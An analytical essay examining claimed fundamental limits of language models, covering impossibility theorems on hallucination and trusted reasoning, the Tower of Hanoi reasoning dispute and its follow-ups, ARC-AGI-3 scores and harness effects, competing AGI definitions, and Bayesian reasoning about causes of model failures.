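Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka's *Hallucination Stations* (2025) bases its claim on running time. As Web Directions quotes the theorem, a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt has N tokens and contains a task of complexity O(N³) or higher, provided that d, the length of the vectors the model uses internally, is less than N. The proof is a single paragraph. A model performs about N² × d operations per token, which is less than N³. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s, implies that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less.

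Taken literally, the impossibility theorem's wording includes very easy tasks, because O(N³) is an upper limit on running time. The theorem must instead concern tasks that require at least about N³ steps. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such tasks exist, but doesn't identify which everyday tasks are among them. For example, the impossibility theorem doesn't cover multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices, although people often call matrix multiplication a cubic problem. The school method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, which is a million when n = 100. The prompt then contains 20,000 numbers, and the square of 20,000 is 400 million, far more than the number of multiplications needed.

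Suppose a task needs N³ steps. With N = 1,000 and d = 500, that is a billion steps, while reading the prompt and producing one token takes about 500 million operations. If the model must answer immediately, the argument may apply, though constant factors matter when the gap is this small. Chain of thought closes the gap. Each further token takes about N × d operations if the model stores its earlier results, as deployed models do, so about 1,000 tokens of reasoning would supply the other 500 million. The time hierarchy theorem then no longer rules out a correct answer, though having enough operations doesn't guarantee one.

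If one step of the reasoning is too hard for a single pass, the model can divide it into smaller ones. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each step of a Turing machine takes only one token. A defender could make the stronger objection that token budgets are limited, since a task that needs 10¹⁵ steps will exhaust any realistic chain of thought. But that limit depends on the available computation and the method used, so a longer budget or a faster method may overcome it.

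Tools weaken the conclusion further. If the model writes a program and runs it on an ordinary computer, the program can take N³ steps or more. The model only has to write the program correctly, which may be difficult, but the program's long running time doesn't make it impossible. Tasks that require exponential time remain out of reach for large inputs, as they are for every other known system.

According to a Web Directions essay, many reports described the result as a "math ceiling" for AI agents, although Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to individual models in the paper's caveats. They accept that several models working together can achieve more, and mention composite systems and methods that add rigorous checks. But the theorem itself refers to "an LLM-based agent", so the press didn't invent the claim about agents. The caveats are more accurate than the theorem's wording, because an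 agent that makes many calls to a model, or runs code, isn't subject to a limit on the computation for one token.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A more recent theorem avoids some of these problems by stating its standards very precisely. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the FORC 2026 conference on responsible computing, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

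- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The main example is deciding whether a program always stops, whatever its input. For an AI system A, the proof constructs a program G, which takes as input another program P and a record of A's working. G first checks that the record is genuine and ends with A concluding that P always stops. If the check fails, G stops. If it passes, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output.

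If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But an accurate A can never approve G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that approval. G would then have to run itself on the same input and return something different from its own output. No program can do that, so G would never finish and A's approval would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know". The people who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that G always finishes, so they can solve a problem that A cannot.

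The proof resembles Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. John Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds can do things no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan don't make that claim. Their human solvers have an advantage because they may assume that A is accurate, not because they understand G better than A does, and their conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. A second AI system could also solve the problem if it assumed A was accurate. But if A used that assumption to approve G, its approval would make the assumption false.

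By the strict definition, some people would also fall short of human-level reasoning. If a mathematician were never wrong, her colleagues trusted her completely, and a computer could simulate her reasoning, the same construction would produce a problem that her colleagues could solve and she couldn't. The definition requires a system to match every person on every problem, which no individual person does.

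The result still holds under some relaxed definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan replace perfect accuracy with a kind of calibration, which requires the system's estimate of the probability that a program finishes to be within 0.25 of the true probability. For any such system that always finishes running, some program provably finishes at least 99% of the time, yet the system always abstains on it. Training the system to recognise G doesn't help either, because the new system has a new G. The theorem also extends to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided the checker itself always finishes and never enters one.

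The result also applies to finite problems. For any time limit T, there is a network of about T points in which the system can't decide whether one point is reachable from another unless it runs for almost T steps. People who trust the system have a short proof that the point is unreachable. Here the system could find the answer by running longer, so the limit is on its efficiency.

Other relaxations do avoid the impossibility. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their theorem doesn't rule out combining accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning under looser definitions that would still be useful in practice. They also say that a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems despite the theorem. For example, a program checker that is wrong once in a million cases isn't accurate in their sense, so the original theorem doesn't limit how many problems it can solve. The calibrated version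 doesn't apply either if the checker's probabilities are badly wrong for even one program. A software company would probably accept such a checker, especially if it only got programs wrong that were written to contradict it.

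## The Tower of Hanoi dispute, diagnosed step by step

Impossibility theorems are one way to argue that language models have a fundamental limit. Another is to give models larger and larger versions of the same puzzle and see where they fail. Researchers at Apple did this in June 2025 and concluded that reasoning models face fundamental barriers. Critics replied that the tests created the barriers.

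### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning sister model V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. No model could use tools. The researchers chose puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move:

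- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n disks has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** On a line with one empty square, n red and n blue pieces swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one opposing piece. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A small boat has to carry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
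- **Blocks World.** Stacks of blocks have to end up in a given order, and only the top block of a stack can move.

Each model gave about 25 answers at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the moves solved the puzzle, but it didn't have to be the shortest solution.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. In River Crossing, Claude with thinking failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 trips, and made its first mistake at about the fourth trip.

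The chain of thought also grew longer as the puzzles got larger, until accuracy was close to collapse. It then shrank, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

The researchers then put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt. The models failed at about the same sizes as before, which surprised the researchers, because following a procedure should be much easier than inventing one. But the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has most of the work to do. The Hanoi algorithm needs no search, but it is recursive. To move ten disks, it calls itself to move nine, which requires moving eight, and so on, and the model has to keep track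 of where it is in these nested calls. The Hanoi result is therefore fair evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps, and the Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence.

### How accurate each move has to be

Moving n disks means moving the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, then the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. If each move is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, as in LeCun's argument. The last column of the table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to the study.

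| Disks | Moves | Accuracy per move for an even chance of success | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.983% | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 99.998% | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 99.99993% | 10.5 million |

With 20 disks, a model can afford only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

If a model is equally likely to make an error on every move, adding a disk roughly squares its success rate, because it doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, so it would be expected to solve about 3% with nine disks. At that rate, it would have a good chance of getting all 25 attempts wrong. R1 did collapse at nine disks, so a small, constant error rate is enough to explain its results.

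Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate so well. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it solved somewhat less than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so a constant error rate would square the success rate, giving 36% even if Claude had solved only 60% of the seven-disk puzzles. The first mistake should also come at about the same point in any long list of moves, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. Its error rate per move apparently rose with the size of the puzzle.

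### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen argued that the longest solutions didn't fit into the 64,000 tokens available. At ten tokens per move, that is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

However, the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, therefore called the objection a "partial truth". Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they ran out of space, and suggests that they chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some incomplete answers, but it doesn't explain wrong moves made before the model stopped. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with ten disks, the first wrong move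 typically came within the first 100 of 1,023.

Lawsen's second objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the study had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. The impossibility is easy to check. If there are agents on both banks after a trip, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The boat can carry at most three agents, so at most three pairs can be on the far bank once agents first arrive there. Someone then has to row back. If all the agents there return, the progress is lost. Otherwise one complete pair has to return, which leaves at most two pairs across. With five pairs in total, the three agents still waiting can then cross together, but with six pairs there are four agents waiting, too many for the boat. Sending over one more pair only restores the previous position.

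Lawsen was right about this, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles too. They explained that larger groups need a boat that holds four, which changes the puzzle. Their main result for River Crossing still holds, because the models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in a boat that holds two. Lawsen also claimed that the models had recognised the impossible puzzles as impossible, but gave no examples.

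A smaller objection concerned Blocks World. Lawsen quoted a prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves, and finding that is much harder than finding just any valid sequence. The revised paper's prompt leaves out the word "minimum".

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as an "error-ridden joke". Claude Opus had written most of it, Lawsen had to correct the token calculation, and according to Marcus, Lawsen admitted that the comment began as a joke. None of that affects the argument about the boat, because anyone can check it.

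### Programs, and people

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about whether a model can reason through the steps. They and Marcus both compare this to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. Marcus also counts the programs as a victory for his view that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code.

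Shojaee and colleagues tested models that had to write out every move themselves, while Lawsen let a computer carry out the moves. His result shows that the models could produce a correct general procedure, which counts against the idea that they had only memorised short solutions. It doesn't show that they could follow the procedure for 255 moves, though someone who only wants the puzzle solved doesn't need them to.

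Marcus thought the weakness in the study's argument was that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Mirzadeh told him the study's point was that the models' process did not look logical, since they failed even when given the algorithm, and not that only models have limits. Marcus's answer is that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without errors, so a machine should meet a higher standard than a person. That demand is reasonable, but it changes the complaint to one about reliability. Failures on tasks where people also fail are good evidence that nobody should use models as calculators, but poor evidence that models can't reason.

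### A million moves without a mistake

Five months after the Apple study, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a perfect solution with 20 disks. Their model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small and not a reasoning model. They never asked it for the whole solution. Each call to the model asked for a single move, and the prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and this strategy:

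1. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With two disks, the small disk moves from the first peg to the second, the large disk from the first to the third, and the small disk from the second to the third. The rule solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passed both to the next call.

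For every move, the program collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including positions in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such answers often came from a model that was already confused. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

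1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³)

Roughly one in 1,000 short answers was wrong. At that rate, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake in the whole run is about 0.1%. If the vote required a lead of only two, it would pick a wrong move about once in a million moves, and the run would probably contain an error.

This calculation requires independent errors. In a test on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs of the model never got the same step wrong. But one step in the full run needed 18 votes. Several answers had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14 for the top disk. The top disk was disk 2, so their move put disk 13 on a smaller disk. If more than half of the answers to a step share a mistake like this, extra votes make the wrong move more likely to win.

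The designers chose the strategy, split the task into single moves, fixed the number of moves in advance and wrote the program that stored the position. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this help and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They add that models usually produce the same strategy when they aren't given one, so the strategy may have been the least important part of the help. In a preliminary experiment, they let models determine how to split up a multiplication. With enough voting, the system got every 5-digit problem right and about 95% of the 6-digit ones.

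Voting accounts for only part of the improvement. Without voting, a model that made an error on one move in 1,000 would solve eight disks 77% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time, far better than the much more capable models in the Apple study. The error rate also stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. Whatever made Claude's errors more frequent on larger puzzles seems to have gone away when each move got a fresh prompt stating the current position. *LEAD* (2026), which studies errors in long tasks, uses a similar prompt that gives the model one position and tells it not to solve the whole puzzle.

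### Results from 2026

Marcus accepted that bigger models might do better, but objected that nobody can know in advance at what puzzle size they will fail. Newer evidence partly supports him. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small versions but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and progress on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

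Utsho and colleagues infer that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, reasoning that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually. But they use the same compounding formula, which implies that a model following the right algorithm with 99.7% accuracy per move would solve 91% of five-disk puzzles, 46% of eight-disk puzzles and 5% of ten-disk puzzles. So we should expect a sharp drop from either kind of model.

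Their program for grading Checker Jumping solutions also accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid. This error could only make scores too high, so it doesn't explain the collapse.

Tools still make a large difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on logical circuits instead of these puzzles. Without tools, the models failed as the circuits got deeper, but running code largely prevented these failures.

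### Working through the four explanations

The first candidate is an expressive limit, but a simple formula gives every move. The number of the disk that moves at step k is one more than the number of times k can be halved before it becomes odd. For example, 100 can be halved twice, to 50 and then 25, so step 100 moves disk 3. Each disk travels around the pegs in a fixed direction, and consecutively numbered disks travel in opposite directions. With ten disks, disk 3 goes from the first peg to the second, then the third, then back to the first. Step 100 is its 13th move, so it starts on the first peg and moves to the second. The full ten-disk solution fits in a table with 1,023 entries, which a large enough feed-forward network can store. For River Crossing with three pairs, the network would only have to store 11 trips.

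So an expressive limit can't explain the failures that started the dispute. With 20 disks, the context window limits a model that has to give the whole solution in one answer. The list of moves takes about 10.5 million tokens, and the longest context window among the models Utsho and colleagues tested is about a million. Splitting the task into separate calls removes this limit without changing any weights.

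Training failure is harder to rule out. Training clearly produced weights that can make a single move, since GPT-4.1 mini made over a million of them, but the models Shojaee and colleagues tested could not reliably write hundreds of moves in one answer. To test whether ordinary training can produce that ability, someone could fine-tune a model on full solutions that include the position after every move, as researchers did with intermediate steps for multiplication and parity. The shrinking chains of thought may also be a result of training. If so, rewarding models for continuing would lengthen them, and the "fundamental" scaling limit would be adjustable.

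Marcus's explanation, distribution shift, is plausible for River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues also suspect that models had seen few examples of this puzzle with more than two pairs. Search difficulty is a poor alternative explanation for three pairs, because six people and a boat can be in at most 128 arrangements, far fewer than the 6,561 legal positions of eight disks. But the training data are secret, so distribution shift remains a guess. A better test would be to invent a new story with the same rules and see whether models that can solve the original also solve the new one.

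Distribution shift explains less for the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4.1 mini had probably never seen most of the positions in the 20-disk run, yet it was about as accurate as with fewer disks. So unfamiliar positions are not the main problem, though unfamiliar lengths could be.

The remaining explanation, unreliability, fits the Hanoi results best. At eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 could solve the puzzle, but not reliably. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by setting its temperature to zero, and it then failed every time. But if a model's most likely next move is wrong at some point in the list, the model will make that mistake on every run at temperature zero, while with sampling it will sometimes choose the right move. The test therefore shows that randomness didn't cause the collapse, but not that the models lacked a correct procedure.

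It is still unclear why the error rate rises in long answers. Self-conditioning on earlier errors can't explain the first wrong move in a list, unless those errors were in the chain of thought. The model may lose track of where the disks are, or long text may make it less accurate in general. A researcher could test these two explanations by having one model solve the ten-disk puzzle in three formats: a plain list of moves, a list with the position after each move, and a separate call for each move. If writing down the positions restores accuracy, the model was losing track of the disks. If only separate calls help, the length of the text is the more likely cause.

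## What each kind of failure says about claims on AGI

Marcus took the Tower of Hanoi results as evidence that language models are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). That conclusion depends on why the models failed and what he means by AGI. Definitions of AGI differ enough that a failure can disqualify a system under one and hardly matter under another.

### Three definitions

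OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. (ARC Prize is a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks.)

A more demanding definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting world events. Under this definition, an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

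- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

| Shortcoming of the system | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can never learn one skill that people can learn | May still be AGI | Not AGI | May still be AGI, if few tasks in each occupation need the skill |
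| It is useless in one office profession | May still be AGI | Not AGI, if it can't learn the profession | Not AGI |
| It does good work, but someone has to check every answer | Not AGI, because it isn't highly autonomous | May still be AGI | Depends on how often good professionals make mistakes |
| It costs ten times as much as a person | May still be AGI | May still be AGI | Not AGI |

The survey's definition contains no error rate, but the comparison with professionals implies one. If a very good accountant misreads one invoice in 200, a system that misreads one in 50 falls short on that task. The word "every" also makes the definition very strict, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail. A system with a 99% chance of qualifying in each of 500 occupations would have less than a 1% chance of qualifying in all of them if the results were independent, though they wouldn't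 be fully independent.

The median expert in the survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the median expert also expects a model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Much of the 20-year gap is probably because the definition requires a far higher success rate, and in every field rather than just software. The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks a model could complete with 80% success would take 3.4 hours, and METR had measured 3.1 hours by May.

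Other forecasts use other definitions, so their dates aren't directly comparable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus for including robotics but not long tasks or new scientific ideas. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. FutureSearch tracks forecasts by researchers who define AGI roughly as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

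### What each diagnosis rules out

Suppose an AI accountant keeps failing to reconcile long ledgers, and a critic concludes that systems of its kind can never become AGI. How well the failure supports that conclusion depends on why the accountant fails.

A proof that no weights can reconcile long ledgers in one forward pass rules out any system that has to answer in one pass. The same weights might still succeed with a chain of thought or a spreadsheet, which human accountants also use. To rule out AGI, an expressive limit would have to cover the whole system, including its tools, on a task that the definition requires and at sizes that occur in practice. None of the theorems in the earlier sections meets all these conditions. The TC0 bound covers only a single forward pass. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem covers entire systems, but it concerns perfect accuracy, which none of the three definitions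 requires. Van Rooij and colleagues' intractability proof would be broad enough if it applied to human behaviour, but it doesn't establish that it does.

A training failure shows that one training recipe doesn't work. This can matter a great deal for forecasts, because a company that keeps using a failing recipe may spend billions without getting closer to AGI. But it doesn't show how long it will take to find a better recipe. Bai and colleagues fixed their multiplication model by adding a training target, whereas researchers had no good way to train networks with hidden layers until the 1980s.

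If the accountant handles British ledgers well and American ones badly, the problem is distribution shift. The firm can't assume the accountant will succeed on Japanese ledgers without testing it on them. This matters most for definitions of AGI that require breadth, because nobody has tested any system on every task in every occupation, and good results in twenty professions are only indirect evidence about another.

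Finally, the accountant may reconcile the same ledger correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday. The firm shouldn't let it file accounts unsupervised, and it doesn't meet OpenAI's requirement of autonomy. But it clearly has the capability to reconcile the ledger, so a critic can't use Tuesday's failure to argue that the architecture lacks it.

### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 were easy to misread in both directions during 2026. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of the games. A score depends on which levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so 1% doesn't mean that the model solved one game in a hundred.

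| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's at the time | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's at the time | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first row shows the best result at the benchmark's launch, after ARC Prize rescored it in April. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports the original best score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports an even lower score of 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

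In May, every leading model scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could solve. Those scores didn't show that language models were incapable of exploring an unfamiliar environment, because they were compatible with all four kinds of failure and nobody had yet ruled out the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a test of the harness. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long conversations to fit in its context. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. The weights were the same in both conditions, so part of the failure came from the harness discarding information.

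Astra's two scores differ for the same reason. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, as if a person had to work from a notebook without remembering why they wrote anything in it. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It had a much larger effect than the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
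|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning than with a little, so more reasoning doesn't always help.

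Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is the right score for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same harness. Many outlets instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses, a mistake TNW admits it made too. On the Standard harness, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. The 99.9% score is more informative about what a customer could achieve with Astra on such games, provided the customer's product has the same features. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the Standard harness, and Astra does not yet meet that expectation.

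The rise from March to September shows that the early scores did not reflect a limit of language models in general. Outsiders can't tell which change caused the rise, because they don't know how Astra's architecture and training differ from those of earlier models.

People made the opposite mistake after Astra's launch. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on Astra as the point when AGI arrived. Astra did learn the games efficiently, and with the adapter it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize had said from the beginning that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect, none of which is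 true of an office.

The score also leaves the other two definitions mostly untested. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, according to a 28 October report in EconoTimes (2026) that gave no newer scores. It is therefore unclear whether Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's charter. On cost, ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost $18,817. That run would have had to cover about 294 games to stay within five times the human cost, more than the benchmark contains.

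High scores on a broad set of tests can also hide unreliability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October 2026, but Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reports that it had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor on a test of factual knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes it as the model least likely to hallucinate, because it had the best score, 54, on an index that runs from −100 to +100. Both reports can be right, because the index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A model that gets more questions right can therefore score higher even if it guesses more often on the rest instead of declining to answer. A score of 54 could mean 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones out of 100, or 60 right,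 6 wrong and 34 declined, and a hospital would much prefer the second model.

### Is persistent unreliability a structural flaw?

Critics of current AI have a good reply to the claim that a model can be unreliable at a task and still have the capability. Models have become vastly larger and still make unpredictable mistakes, so the design itself may be the cause. Reliability has improved only slightly over two years of new models, which seems to support this. Rabanser and colleagues found similar scores across companies and describe an industry-wide plateau.

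But we should expect mistakes at every scale with or without a structural flaw. Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the error rate of one family of models, from 16% to 8%, 4% and 2%. Another family has a permanent floor of 5%, and only the errors above the floor are halved, so its error rate falls from 16% to 10.5%, 7.8% and 6.4%. Both families still make mistakes after growing a thousandfold, so the largest model's mistakes alone can't show which family has the floor. The evidence for a floor is that each increase in size cuts the error rate by a smaller proportion than the one before.

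Even a floor needn't come from the architecture. The models may have been trained on similar data or with similar methods of rewarding answers, or the benchmark may contain errors like those in τ-bench. To show that the architecture causes the floor, someone would have to change it while keeping the data and training the same, and see whether the floor moves. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for their largest models.

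The structural argument would be much stronger if someone could derive the floor from the architecture. Guo (2026) claims to do this in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. Guo argues that each reasoning step can move only a limited amount of information through the network, and that past a critical depth no amount of training can raise accuracy. The depth depends only on the number of layers and the width of the vectors, and Guo measures it at 19 to 31 across twelve transformer architectures. Fine-tuning on the shortest possible solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

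If "depth" means steps inside one forward pass, the limit resembles those that chain of thought is known to relax. If it means written steps, the limit is hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5 could usually carry out over 2,000 steps in one answer. Guo also reports that systems with tools outperform reasoning models on software benchmarks, at about a third of the cost per task. So even if the theorem is right, the limit applies to a model working alone, and none of the three definitions requires an AGI to work without tools.

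The critics do have a point, though, because a flaw in the architecture would be a more likely cause of the failures if reliability did not improve after large changes in scale, training data and harness.

### How much one result should change the diagnosis

Bayes' rule can give a rough probability for each explanation after a new result. It multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the result if that explanation were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

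Suppose an engineer considers three explanations for a model's errors and then learns that a model ten times larger makes half as many. (Distribution shift is left out because the test inputs resemble the training data.)

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive limit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Training failure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
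| Unreliability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

If an expressive limit caused the failures, the result would be unlikely, because a model usually can't get halfway past such a limit just by growing. It would still be possible, since a larger model often has more layers, and some of the failed tasks may have needed only a few more. The result lowers the probability of an expressive limit from 20% to about 4% and raises the probability of unreliability only from 50% to 64%. It is strong evidence against a limit, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two explanations.

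A sceptic might start with a probability of 0.6 for an expressive limit and 0.2 for each of the other two. The same result would reduce the 0.6 to about 0.21. The sceptic and the engineer would still disagree, but both should now consider an expressive limit the least likely of the three.

Suppose instead that the larger model makes almost as many errors as the smaller one. If that result has probability 0.8 under an expressive limit, 0.4 under a training failure and 0.2 under unreliability, the engineer's posteriors are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The result supports the critics' argument, because it roughly doubles the probability of an expressive limit, but such a limit is still less likely than not.

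Repeated runs can separate training failure from unreliability. Suppose the larger model did halve the errors, and the engineer then runs every task eight times and finds that different tasks fail each time. If this result has a probability of 0.05 under an expressive limit, 0.2 under a training failure and 0.8 under unreliability, it raises the probability of unreliability from 64% to 89%.

All these likelihoods are guesses, and real systems often have several problems at once, so the calculated probabilities are only rough. The calculation is useful because people have to say beforehand which results would change their minds. If a critic gives every possible result the same probability under a structural limit as under the alternatives, no experiment can count for or against the critic's claim.

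### Who relies on which failure

In September 2026, LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His main objection is to how they are trained. He thinks predicting text isn't enough and machines should learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. The systems he proposes are also neural networks, so this isn't an objection to neural networks in general. His slide about compounding errors is a separate argument about reliability. Astra's results are some evidence against his main objection. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions, using its own shorthand for objects, controls and plans. But those games are small, orderly worlds, and LeCun could reasonably reply that the physical world is much harder to describe.

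Marcus, who disputed in September that Astra is AGI, bases his argument mainly on distribution shift. Astra's success on the test games is evidence against the strongest version of his thesis, because those games were meant to be new to the models. That evidence is weaker if OpenAI trained Astra on the public games or similar ones, which would have made the test games more familiar.

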